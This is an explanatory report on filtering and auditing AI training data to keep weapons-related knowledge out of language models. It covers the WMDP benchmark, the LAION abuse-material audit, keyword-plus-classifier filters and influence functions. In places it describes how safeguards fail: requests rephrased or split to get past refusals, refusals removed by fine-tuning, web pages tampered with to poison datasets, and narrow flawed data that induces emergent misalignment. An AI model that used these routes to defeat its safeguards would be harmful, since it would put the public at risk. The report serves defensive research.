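# Curating and auditing training data to keep dangerous capabilities out of AI models

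## What are data curation and data audits meant to do?

Data curation means choosing, cleaning, removing and adding the material an AI model learns from. A data audit is a systematic examination of what a dataset contains, where it came from and what risks it carries. Developers curate data for many reasons, such as deleting duplicates, protecting privacy and respecting copyright. Governments and safety researchers also look to curation as a way to keep a model from acquiring dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could help someone cause severe harm.

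A language model learns most of what it knows from its training text, so if a developer removes the text that teaches how to make a virus more transmissible, the model should know little about how to do it. This is hard to test, and almost all the public experiments use harmless substitutes for dangerous knowledge and models far smaller than the ones leading companies sell.

### How a model gets its abilities from data

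A large language model is a network with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, developers run the network over a huge body of text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position, the network computes a probability for every possible next token. The loss measures how bad these predictions are. For each token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next, and developers average this over the text. A probability of one half gives a loss of about 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives about 4.6. After each batch of text, an algorithm adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A network whose weights encode some virology predicts the next word of a virology paper better, so the adjustments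 push the weights toward encoding virology, even though nobody set out to teach it.

A shorter stage follows, which developers call annealing or midtraining. Usage varies, but *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines midtraining broadly as any phase between pretraining and the final training, usually with more specialised data such as code and mathematics. According to *ReMiT* (2026), high-quality text displaces general web text during this stage, while the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, falls almost to zero. The stage matters for safety because the specialised data is often scientific, and a filter that covers only the web text used in pretraining can miss it.

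Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset. This teaches it to follow instructions, hold a conversation and refuse certain requests.

Pretraining uses far more data than the later stages of training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, midtraining 100 billion, and a further stage on long documents 50 or 100 billion. Post-training, which covers everything after that, used 45 billion by the count in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), so pretraining was about 130 times larger. For the larger Olmo model, the stages through long documents took about 47 days and post-training about nine. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper,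 O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer who finds out at the end of such a run that a filter let the wrong documents through may have to start again.

This would matter less if developers could delete knowledge from a trained model, but so far they mostly cannot, because a network does not store its knowledge of a subject such as virology in one separate place. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, conclude from earlier work that a capability is extremely hard to remove once the base model has it, and that later training mainly draws out what the model learned in pretraining. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, quote an older description of fine-tuning as a thin "wrapper" over capabilities that remain underneath.

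Researchers can partly see this happening inside the models. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compared a model's internal activity on the same inputs before and after unlearning, a family of methods that try to remove knowledge from a trained model. Almost nothing had changed in the first two thirds of the layers. The difference appeared near the output, where the network converts its internal state into words. Knowledge that survives in this way can return by accident. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026), fine-tuning on unrelated material could bring back an erased concept, apparently by moving the weights back along the path the erasure had taken. Similarly, O'Brien and colleagues found that a leading suppression method quickly stopped working in a larger language model after further training on ordinary Wikipedia text.

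The same facts make curation appealing. If fine-tuning works best by amplifying something already there, then a model that has never been trained on a subject should be harder to teach. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) provides evidence for this. Fine-tuning taught the link between a technical term and its identifier most readily where pretraining had left a weak trace of that link, and less well, though still to some extent, where the term had hardly occurred.

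### The UK government's four practices

The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), published days before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, can serve as a starting point for most discussion of data audits as a safety measure. It lists nine processes that frontier AI companies might adopt. "Data input controls and audits" is one of two that the government added to the commitments leading companies had already made in July 2023. The list is not binding, and the government called it a potential menu. The section on data describes four groups of practices.

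Responsible collection comes before any audit. A developer checks the legal basis for using the data, considers copyright, and collects no more than it needs, since harmful material that never enters the dataset doesn't have to be removed. The government also suggested "data pruning", on the ground that a smaller, cleaner dataset can produce a better model. Newer evidence casts doubt on that advice for large models. In the experiments of *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), large models that trained for long enough improved even with text that standard quality filters would discard. The experiments tested low-quality text, not material about weapons, but they suggest that a developer of very large models cannot count on safety filtering to improve the model's quality as well.

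The next practice is to audit the data before training on it. The government wanted developers to look for information that could enhance dangerous capabilities, such as material on making weapons, and also for private information, biases, abusive content and misinformation. Software has to do most of the reading because no staff could get through trillions of tokens, but people, including specialists, should check its work. A biosecurity expert may recognise that a passage is relevant to weapons when a layman would see ordinary microbiology. Audits should also cover fine-tuning datasets, including those that customers supply. If tests of a finished model reveal a worrying ability, an audit can help to find out how far the training data contributed.

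The third group, mitigation, covers what a developer does with the findings. Removing data is the obvious response, but the government listed others. Developers can use audit results in a risk assessment before any model exists to test. They can use labelled harmful text to train a model to refuse related requests, or to build tools that detect such requests. If an audit shows that something is missing, they can add data.

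The fourth purpose is external scrutiny, which conflicts with commercial interests because training data is valuable intellectual property. Proposed compromises include privacy-preserving access for auditors, synthetic versions of a dataset without the sensitive parts, and general information for the public with fuller information for regulators. A successful audit also creates a security risk because it gathers the most dangerous passages in the corpus in one place, and the government advised storing such findings securely. O'Brien and colleagues published their models and code but withheld their filtered dataset out of caution.

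### Curation beside the other safeguards

Curation changes what a model learns. Refusal training changes how the model responds to a harmful request but leaves most of the underlying knowledge in place. Input and output classifiers block dangerous questions and answers without changing the model. Unlearning changes a trained model's weights to suppress knowledge it already has.

Each of these methods has a weakness. Users get round refusals by rephrasing a request or splitting it into innocent-looking steps, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, reports that a few dozen harmful examples can sometimes completely undo refusal training. Classifiers work well against ordinary misuse but less well against attacks designed to defeat them. Unlearning has the survival problem described above, and *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) observes that a model can often recover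 an unlearned fact by reasoning from related facts.

Curation's weakness is that it withholds knowledge from every user, whatever their purpose. Much of the relevant material is dual-use, meaning that it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Text that would help an attacker modify a pathogen may also help a vaccine researcher, and a model trained without it is less able to help either of them. A company that keeps the knowledge in the model and controls access to it can serve the researcher and refuse the attacker, if its controls work.

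Those controls do not hold for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and alter. With a closed model, the company runs the classifiers on its own servers, watches for misuse, bans users and can withdraw a bad version, as OpenAI did in April 2025 when an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, which it released for download and which, by Casper and colleagues' count, is downloaded more than three million times a month. Anyone who holds the weights can decline to run the classifier, and people have already published thousands of open models with the refusals trained out. The only protection left is whatever is built into the weights. Enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make the amount required very large.

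This work is also urgent. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) estimate in the *International AI Safety Report* that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by less than a year. If that is right, capabilities that worried the makers of closed models soon appear in open-weight models, which nobody can recall once they are released. Closed models could also be stolen, and the thieves would get them without their classifiers, though Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such a theft as of December 2025.

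### Forget domains, retain domains and stand-ins

Before a curation experiment, researchers need to define what the model should not learn, which they call the forget domain or sometimes the target domain. The retain domain is everything the model should still learn. Rathi and Radford's goal is a model that is as bad as possible on the forget domain and nearly as good as an unfiltered model on the retain domain. Both criteria are necessary because a filter that removed every scientific text could meet the first while also removing knowledge the model should keep.

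The part of the retain domain closest to the subject being forgotten is the hardest to protect. Rathi and Radford chose medicine as the subject to forget and biology as the closest subject to retain. They measured loss on medical papers from PubMed, biology papers from bioRxiv, and, for more distant knowledge, papers in physics, mathematics and philosophy. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) uses the same division. In a good result, the model has a higher loss than an unfiltered model on the medical text and about the same loss on the other text.

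Rathi and Radford used medicine, which is not a dangerous subject, because small models are too poor at dangerous tasks for filtering to have anything to remove. Their models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and they say they lacked the resources to train models large enough to give a signal on real dangerous capabilities. Even on medicine, their largest models did poorly in early trials until the researchers switched to a collection of educational web pages with more biomedical text.

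Another reason not to test models on actual weapons-making knowledge, whatever their size, is that a public exam on it would itself be a hazard. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) therefore sorts knowledge into three levels. Green is general science, which a model should keep. Red is directly hazardous, like a recipe for smallpox. Yellow is knowledge that is a precursor, neighbour or component of the red. The paper's test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), covers only yellow knowledge. It has roughly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security, and cost over $200,000 to make. A typical question is which virus-based carrier delivers genes efficiently to both dividing and non-dividing cells, something a gene therapist needs to know.

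According to Li and colleagues, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon, but one with a high score may still be unable to put that knowledge together in the right order. The multiple-choice format also makes scores harder to interpret. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer gets 46 percent of the biology questions right, compared with 25 percent for blind guessing. They trained their own 6.9-billion-parameter models only until the unfiltered version passed 50 percent. A model with real knowledge could therefore score about the same on the raw test as one using this shortcut, so the researchers built stricter subsets of questions to separate them.

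Medicine has a different flaw as a stand-in for weapons knowledge. It is a huge subject, and a filter can remove nearly all of its text, while the knowledge that matters for a weapon may be a small part of virology. Casper and colleagues interpret the evidence so far as showing that filtering is more durable for entire fields of science than for niche topics, so success with medicine may overstate how well filtering would work on weapons knowledge.

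### Removed data, absent capabilities and safe systems

A developer may claim that it removed certain data, that its model lacks a certain capability, or that its system is safe. The first claim does not guarantee the second, and the second does not guarantee the third.

Removing data about a dangerous capability does not ensure that the model lacks it. Filters miss some of the data, and models can learn from small amounts. Rathi and Radford recall that users could get basic French from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, although it was trained on English documents with only an occasional French phrase. A model may also infer things that were not in its training data. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a model combining general chemistry with unrelated optimisation techniques to help with a harmful synthesis. In 2023 the UK government warned that curation might prove insufficient as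 models got better at generalising, and recommended it as one safeguard among several. Only tests of the model itself can show whether the capability is missing, and for an open-weight model those tests have to include attempts to train the capability back in.

A model's lack of a dangerous capability does not make a system safe, because the system also includes tools, filters and users, any of which can supply what the weights lack. O'Brien and colleagues used another AI model to help write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. Their filtered models did well on these questions when the prompt included the relevant abstract, which a search engine could also supply. The researchers reasonably object that a person who can find the paper with a search engine may not need the model much. But a model that can read and explain the paper is still useful to someone who could not follow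 it alone. A model without knowledge of virology may also have other dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computers.

A system can be safe even if its model contains dangerous knowledge, provided the model is closed and the controls on it work. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a mixed arrangement, in which a provider gives everyone a model trained on filtered data and lets trusted users connect it to a database of the missing material. The safety of this arrangement would depend largely on how well the provider checks its users.

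## What does an audit of training data examine, and what have audits found?

An auditor first establishes where a training dataset came from and what it contains, then scans it with software, reads samples, sends doubtful material to specialists and records the results. Researchers have done parts of this for several large public datasets, mostly looking for abuse imagery, bias or poor-quality text. Published searches for weapons knowledge are rare, and the clearest example is a count of 17 chemical terms.

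### Sources and composition

*Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* (Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur, 2024) describes a supply chain in which people write text, aggregators scrape or buy it, processors clean it, and developers train on it, sometimes together with material from specialised vendors. One aggregator, Common Crawl, publishes copies of a large part of the web, and many text datasets derive from it. An auditor has to trace data back through this chain because someone may have tampered with it early on, for instance by editing a web page that crawlers regularly visit. Synthetic data, meaning text that another AI model wrote, is harder to trace because a developer can generate it privately, and there may be no record of it outside the company.

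*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) reports one of the first audits of a web-scale text dataset. It examines the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4), which developers had used to train some of the largest English models of the time. C4's creators took Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot and removed very short pages, lines without a final punctuation mark, and any page with a word from a public list of obscene terms. These simple filters left 365 million documents with 156 billion tokens, about a ninth of the unfiltered English text.

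Dodge and colleagues counted tokens by website and found that the largest source was Google's patent site. They also found about 34 million tokens, roughly 0.02 percent of the corpus, from 58,394 pages on US military websites. Some of the text was produced by software. More than a tenth of the patents came from offices that require filings in languages other than English, so many of these were probably machine translations, and some older patents had been digitized with error-prone scanning software. This kind of breakdown mainly helps safety auditors decide where to look. A large collection of patents or scientific papers deserves a closer search for technical methods than a large collection of recipes.

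The UK government's 2023 guidance called the amount and variety of data simple, reliable predictors of risk that can serve as a fallback where more targeted checks fall short. That seems right for broad abilities, but these measures would not help much with a narrow ability that depends on a few hundred documents, because so few documents would hardly change either measure.

Dodge and colleagues also searched the corpus for test questions and found 2 to 25 percent of the reference answers for several text-generation tests, word for word. A safety auditor should make the same check for tests of dangerous capabilities, since a model trained on the answers may look more capable than it is.

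### What the filters removed

An audit can also examine the text that a filter removed. C4's filter, which used a list of obscene words, had removed about 30 million documents, and Dodge and colleagues took a random sample of 100,000 of them. They used software to sort the sample into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31 percent of the documents, were largely sexual. Some of the others concerned science, medicine, law or politics.

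Dodge and colleagues used a statistical model of dialects to estimate that the word list removed 42 percent of the documents in African American English and 32 percent of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2 percent in White-aligned English. The model was built from tweets and census data, so its dialect labels are rough, but the gap is too large to dismiss. The researchers advised against using word lists to filter web text at all. A weapons filter could similarly discard ordinary microbiology that shares vocabulary with dangerous work, and its makers would not notice unless they read the discarded text.

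### Scanning for rare items

Breakdowns by website do not reveal individual harmful items, so an auditor needs to scan the whole dataset. The best-known case involves LAION-5B, a list of links to about 5.8 billion captioned pictures on the web. The makers of the image generator Stable Diffusion trained it on parts of this list. LAION, the non-profit that compiled the list, had run its own filters for illegal content before release. According to Fortune (2023), David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory began investigating in September 2023, after another researcher told him about suspicious keywords in the image descriptions.

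In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) combined four methods to look for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file. Changing one pixel changes the code completely, so this method finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, gives similar codes to similar-looking pictures, so it can match an altered copy. Nearest-neighbour queries look for pictures that a model represents in nearly the same way as a given picture. Classifiers estimate how likely an unfamiliar picture is to be illegal.

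Both kinds of hash depend on child-protection organisations' databases of known material. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* explains that the researchers did not view the material. They reported matches to the authorised US clearing house, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed them where it could. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* reports that the researchers found 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside parties validated 1,008.

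That is about one confirmed link in every 5.8 million. A random sample of a million links would have had a 16 percent chance of including at least one. If it included none, an auditor could conclude only, with 95 percent confidence, that the rate was below three per million, which would still allow for more than 17,000 such links in the full list. Earlier audits of web text nevertheless relied on samples. *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (2025) cites one that covered 1 percent of Common Crawl's files because of hardware constraints.

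Human sampling is more useful for checking the scanner. People who read a sample of the flagged items can estimate precision, the share of flagged items that are harmful. Recall, the share of harmful items that the scanner flags, is harder to estimate because it also requires a sample of the unflagged items, where harmful ones may again be too rare to turn up.

LAION took the dataset down in December 2023 and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. It compared the entries with 16.2 million hashes from two child-protection organisations and further hashes from Thiel, and removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 from the Stanford report (LAION, 2024). It didn't have to open the links because it had already computed hashes of the images in 2023 to guard against tampering. As a precaution, it also removed about 65 million entries that combined suspicious keywords with a very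 high score from an automated detector of unsafe images. About 5.5 billion entries remained.

LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound because many of the links were probably dead, but the bound covers only material its partners already knew about. A hash list cannot identify new images, and Thiel had also found new candidates that outside parties later verified. LAION conceded that the best current filters were not reliable enough on their own and recommended that other dataset builders also obtain hash lists.

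Hash matching is poorly suited to finding weapons knowledge, because the same laboratory procedure can appear in a journal article, a thesis and a forum post in entirely different words, which produce different hashes. Possessing the text is also often legal, so nobody has the same reason to keep a database of every copy.

### A search for weapons knowledge

The closest thing to a published weapons audit is *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (Altemir Mariñas, Sternfeld and colleagues, 2025), which studies the training data of Apertus, a family of open models from Switzerland. The researchers used Elasticsearch, a common search engine for large document collections, to index 8.6 trillion of the 15.2 trillion tokens. They then searched the index for slurs, obscene words and 17 chemical terms picked from a book on chemical weapons.

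The chemical search produced 2.96 million hits in English, 580,000 in German and smaller numbers in six other languages. Most were for common substances such as glycerine and nitric acid, which often appear in innocent text. More worryingly, the search also found rare terms that the researchers regard as unequivocally connected to making chemical weapons. A substantial number of those hits were in languages other than English, so a developer that filters only its English data would leave them in.

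These counts are a poor measure of dangerous knowledge, because a page that names a chemical weapon may only be describing a war or a treaty, and a useful set of instructions may name only the ingredients. The paper does not report that chemists read the matching documents, and it calls the same figures documents in one place and hits in another. It also leaves out biology. O'Brien and colleagues did scan an entire corpus for biology related to weapons, but they did so to build a filter for an experiment, not to describe what the corpus contained.

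Later tests of the same model family suggest that names in the training data do not necessarily give a model the ability to help build a weapon. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes tests in which the developers removed refusals from versions of the model and asked for instructions for weapons that someone might make at home. The answers looked realistic, but none of those examined contained enough information to build the weapon or went beyond what was already on the web. The developers excluded biological and nuclear weapons as impractical for a home attacker. They also tested a newer model, so the results do not directly show what earlier models had learned from the indexed text.

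Altemir Mariñas and colleagues audited the Apertus training data, trial runs included, with less than 0.1 percent of the computing power used to train the model, so expense is not a good explanation for the shortage of such audits. They could do the audit because the Apertus data is open. For companies with closed data, *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) lists outside checks such as security certificates and tests of models and safeguards, but no audits of training data.

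### Expert review and records

Specialists could turn a list of search hits into something closer to an audit by choosing the search terms, reading a sample of the documents that match each term, and judging whether the passages would help someone make a weapon. They could rate the passages using the green, yellow and red levels that Li and colleagues devised for their test questions.

Auditing is harder still when the data is in many languages. Dodge and colleagues describe an earlier project in which 51 volunteers, who together spoke 70 languages, checked five multilingual web datasets for text quality and correct language labels. To follow up the non-English hits in Apertus, an auditor would need people who can read the language and also understand the chemistry, and far fewer people can do both.

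The auditor then records what the dataset contains and what the checks found. The usual model for this record is the datasheet, a set of standard questions about how a dataset was made, what is in it and what its makers intend it for. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed it in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018). A datasheet is hard to complete for web data because nobody knows who wrote most of it. Dodge and colleagues therefore recommend that the documentation of a web dataset cover its sources, the text it includes and the text its filters excluded.

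A datasheet's value depends on how well the data was checked. LAION had answered datasheet questions about LAION-5B, correctly explaining that each entry was a link with a caption, but still did not know what some of the links led to. Dodge and colleagues also advise dataset makers to give outsiders a place to report problems. The LAION case supports this advice, since LAION complained that it had heard of Thiel's findings from a journalist one day before publication, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or longer.

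### Fine-tuning data and customers' uploads

Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller than pretraining datasets, so an auditor can examine them more closely. The UK government has pointed out that both fine-tuning data and human feedback influence a model out of proportion to their size. In human feedback, people compare or rate a model's answers, and the developer trains the model toward the ones they prefer. If the raters reward answers to harmful requests, the model learns to answer such requests.

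Training data can be dangerous even when its subject looks harmless. Researchers have found that a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, can start to behave badly on unrelated questions, which they call emergent misalignment. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, reproduced the effect with four datasets, each half harmless and half flawed. One flawed half contained school mathematics problems with mistakes in the solutions, which a scan for dangerous topics would not flag. The others contained objectionable opinions, insecure code, and bad medical advice.

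This matters especially for the datasets that customers upload to fine-tune a model. The UK government wanted companies to audit these datasets with methods that protect customers' privacy. A company that searched only for weapons-related words could approve a dataset that makes the model more willing to help with weapons.

Kowal and colleagues tested ways of finding such examples automatically. They fine-tuned two models, with seven and eight billion parameters, and had another AI model score the results for traits such as "evil" on a scale from 0 to 100. They then ranked every training example by its estimated contribution to the trait and retrained without the highest-ranked ones. The trait score fell substantially in every setting.

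Their fastest method uses the fact that a trait often corresponds to a direction in a model's internal activity. It runs each training example through the model and measures how strongly the activity points in that direction. This took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 1,161 seconds for a standard influence calculation, so a company could plausibly check every upload this way. The experiments were fairly easy in one respect, because half of each dataset was flawed, and a customer trying to hide bad examples would mix in far fewer. The method detects behavioural traits and would need adapting to detect text that teaches a technical skill.

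### Tracing an ability back to the data

Auditors can also start from the trained model. If a test shows that a model can plan a hazardous procedure, the developer will want to find the documents the model learned this from and remove them before training the next one.

Dodge and colleagues used a simple check to look for the source of a model's bias in its training data. The question-answering model, built on C4, tended to associate Jewish people with positive statements and Arab people with negative ones. Among the emotionally loaded words in C4 paragraphs that mentioned each group, 73.2 percent were positive for "Jewish" and 65.7 percent for "Arab". There was no gap in articles from Al Jazeera. The results are consistent with the model having learned the bias from its data, but the researchers acknowledge that this does not prove a causal link.

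Corpus search makes such work possible on much larger datasets. The fastest tools use a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that begins there. Occurrences of the same phrase are next to each other in this list, so a computer can find them by repeatedly halving the range it searches, much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary. A corpus of 4.6 trillion tokens takes about 42 halvings.

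*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to connect a model's answers with its training data. The tool finds the longest stretches of an answer that appear word for word in the data, keeps the most unusual ones and shows the documents that contain them. For one of the Allen Institute's Olmo models, it searches 3.2 billion documents, including the mid-training and fine-tuning data, in about 4.5 seconds per answer. In one case, after the model solved a mathematics competition problem, the tool found a step of the calculation word for word in the fine-tuning data.

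Liu and colleagues warn against assuming that a training document caused a model's answer just because the text matches. The model might have written the same sentence without that document. A match is still useful in a safety audit because it proves that the material was in the training data.

Failing to find a match proves much less than finding one. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code snippets whose variables had been renamed. Each new name broke the match, and for longer snippets the tool often failed to rank the true source first. Similarly, it would fail to trace a laboratory method that a model explained in its own words.

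In *InfiniSearch*, Ruckdeschel, Bogers and Rogers (2026) try to get around this by having a language model suggest synonyms and related terms before the search. On a standard set of 301 queries, this raised the share of relevant documents that the search returned from 69.6 to 85.0 percent. But the expanded searches returned nearly four million documents per query, of which about 228 on average were relevant. After the system narrowed these down to the best 1,000, only 39 percent of the relevant documents remained. That is enough for a researcher who wants a few good examples, but not for an auditor who needs to find every dangerous document.

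### Influence functions

Influence functions attempt to estimate cause directly. They address the question of how a model's output would change if one training example had been missing. The only sure way to find out is to train the model again without it, which is out of the question for billions of examples, so researchers approximate the answer from the finished model. In the form that Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give, the influence of a training example z on an output q is

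I(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here L is the loss. The gradient ∇L(z) has one number for each weight in the model, which is the rate at which the loss on z would rise if that weight increased slightly. H, the Hessian, describes the curvature of the average training loss, and its inverse is used with ∇L(z) to estimate how the weights would shift if z were removed. Multiplying this estimated shift by the gradient for q gives its effect on the output. A high positive score means that the model would have predicted q less well without z.

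The formula assumes that training has brought the weights to a true minimum of the loss, which rarely happens with large networks. For a model with a billion weights, the Hessian would have a billion rows and a billion columns, so researchers use simplified versions of it. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) was the first work to apply the method to large language models, with up to 52 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues consider the method intractable for trillions of tokens of training data.

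Sindlinger and colleagues ran a controlled test of whether influence functions identify the right training examples. They chose a property, such as a grammatical construction or a fact, and separated the training sentences that contained it from the rest. They then trained one model on all the sentences and another on only those without the property. If only the first model learned the property, it must have done so from the separated sentences, and a good influence method should rank those highly. The models were small and trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens. The top-ranked sentences were relevant on average but did not always contain the property, and the results varied with the method and the kind of property.

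Earlier results with larger models, which Sindlinger and colleagues review, are not much better. For models of 7 and 35 billion parameters, documents supporting a fact appeared among the 500 most influential in only 30 to 55 percent of cases. In another comparison, an ordinary keyword search was better than influence methods at finding documents that state a fact.

But a document that doesn't state a fact may still help a model learn it. Sindlinger and colleagues describe a study by Dai and colleagues of 15 grammatical patterns, in which filters picked out the sentences that showed each pattern directly. Removing the most influential of the other sentences lowered the models' accuracy more than removing the same number at random. If models learn technical knowledge the way they learn grammar, which nobody has shown, they could learn part of a dangerous procedure from text that no keyword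 audit would flag.

An auditor can check an influence estimate by removing the suspected examples and retraining the model, as Kowal and colleagues did. This takes a lot of compute even in small studies. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which applies influence functions to grammar, reports using about 5,700 GPU-hours for it. The check is worth making when enough compute is available, because according to *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), several recent studies have found only a weak relation between influence estimates and the effects of removing or reweighting the data. Hausenloy and colleagues add that some abilities may not trace back to particular examples.

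*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could try several training data attribution methods and report only the one that supports their claim. A developer could do this to argue that a suspect dataset did not contribute to a dangerous ability, so an auditor should ask for results from more than one method.

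## How is dangerous material found in a very large corpus?

An auditor can learn a lot from a sample of search hits, but a developer removing dangerous material has to decide whether to keep each document in the dataset. O'Brien and colleagues had about 410 million documents in their pretraining data alone. Running a large language model over all of them would be very expensive, so cheap and fairly crude software has to do most of the filtering.

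### Why most flagged documents are harmless

Dangerous documents are rare, so even an accurate filter can be wrong most of the time when it flags something. In a hypothetical corpus of 500 million documents, 0.1 percent, or 500,000, are dangerous. A filter with a recall of 95 percent flags 475,000 of these and misses 25,000. If its false-positive rate is 1 percent, it also flags about 5 million of the 499.5 million harmless documents. Its precision, the share of flagged documents that are dangerous, is therefore only about 9 percent.

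The developer can then run a slower classifier, a model trained to sort text into categories, on only the flagged documents. If this classifier has 95 percent recall and a 5 percent false-positive rate, it will flag about 95 percent of the dangerous documents in that set and about 5 percent of the harmless ones.

| | Dangerous, flagged | Harmless, flagged | Dangerous, missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
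| Filter alone | 475,000 | 4,995,000 | 25,000 | 9% |
| Filter, then classifier | 451,250 | 249,750 | 48,750 | 64% |

Precision rises to about 64 percent, but the number of missed documents nearly doubles because each dangerous document now has two chances to be missed. This may be a bad trade. The 5 million harmless documents are only 1 percent of the corpus, so a developer might hardly notice losing them unless they all came from one field, such as virology. The extra 23,750 dangerous documents missed could do more harm, since models can learn from small amounts of text.

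The calculation assumes that the filter and the classifier make errors independently, so the classifier is no more likely to mislabel a document that the filter mislabeled than any other document. In practice, both are likely to mislabel the same documents. In the extreme case, the classifier would also flag every harmless document that the filter wrongly flagged, and precision would stay at about 9 percent. Shared errors would also mean that the classifier adds fewer misses. If both missed the same 25,000 dangerous documents, adding the classifier would cause no new misses. A developer can find out how much the errors overlap only by testing the classifier on documents that the filter has already flagged.

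The same arithmetic matters when reading published scores. Researchers often combine precision P and recall R into one number, F1 = 2PR/(P + R), which is 1 for a perfect classifier. On a test set in which half the documents are dangerous, the invented filter would have a precision of 99 percent and an F1 of 0.97. In the corpus of 500 million documents, its F1 would be 0.16. An F1 score is therefore of little use for predicting how a filter will perform on a real corpus unless one also knows how common dangerous documents were in the test set.

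### A keyword list followed by a classifier

O'Brien and colleagues built a two-stage system of this kind. They started with labelled papers that the makers of the WMDP test had collected: 24,453 "proxy papers" on subjects close to the test's biology questions, and 66,360 papers on general biology. They kept some of these back for testing and gave 15,231 proxy papers to Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, with a prompt to extract scientific terms that seldom appear in ordinary text. In a second pass, the model checked whether each term, taken alone, was relevant to biological risk. To remove terms that were too common in general biology, the researchers kept only those with at least 40 percent of their occurrences in proxy papers, which left 6,178 terms.

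The filter then searched every document for these terms. A document with fewer than two of them went straight into the training data. That cleared 91.58 percent of the pretraining documents and 90.64 percent of the annealing documents. This stage needs only ordinary processors and is easy to divide among many machines.

The remaining documents, about 35 million from pretraining, could go to ModernBERT-Large, a classifier with 395 million parameters, far fewer than a modern chatbot. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned it on 198,184 labelled documents, about a third of them proxies. They worried that a classifier trained only on journal papers would fail to recognise the same knowledge in a lecture or an exam, so they used a smaller Llama model to rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles. They also used the larger Llama model to label about 75,000 web pages that the keyword list had flagged.

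ModernBERT can read 8,192 tokens at once. The system splits longer documents into chunks and flags the whole document if any chunk scores above a threshold, so a long document has more chances to be flagged than a short one. The researchers set the threshold at 0.0105, so they removed any document to which the classifier gave a probability above 1.05 percent of being a proxy. This removed 4.96 percent of the annealing documents, roughly half of those that the keyword list had flagged. A threshold of 0.5 removed only 2.02 percent, so the choice of threshold can matter as much as the choice of classifier.

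Even when the classifier checked both datasets, the whole filtering effort added only 0.83 percent to the computation for training a 6.9-billion-parameter model. Generating synthetic examples for the classifier took about half of that, and running it on the corpus took less than a third. The filtering took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 processors. If the classifier had read every pretraining document, classifying them would have taken roughly twelve times as much computation, assuming similar lengths. The percentage should be lower for a larger model, because the computation needed to train on each token grows with the size of the model, while the computation needed to classify it stays the same.

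The filter's accuracy is harder to judge than its cost. On test papers, the keyword list had 98 percent recall and 58 percent precision. When O'Brien and colleagues added the web pages and other text to the test, precision fell to 44 percent. About 36 percent of the documents in that larger test were proxies, so flagging every document would have given 36 percent precision. The list evidently clears text unrelated to biology well but has trouble telling one kind of biology from another.

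The recall figure is also less reassuring than it looks, because most of the proxy documents in the test were papers, or rewritten papers, from the collection that supplied the keywords. The list had already flagged the web pages in the test, so they could not show which pages it would miss. O'Brien and colleagues did not measure accuracy on the real corpus because labelling enough of it would have been too much work. They argue that recall must have been high enough, since the models trained on the filtered data did much worse on the WMDP questions.

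O'Brien and colleagues also read a few of the documents that both stages had rejected, and concluded that false positives were probably common. These were often pages about the social and economic effects of COVID-19, such as a news report on oil prices and an encyclopedia entry on a basketball tournament that the pandemic had cut short. They still think removing too little is a more common problem than removing too much, because their models performed well even with nearly a tenth of the data removed.

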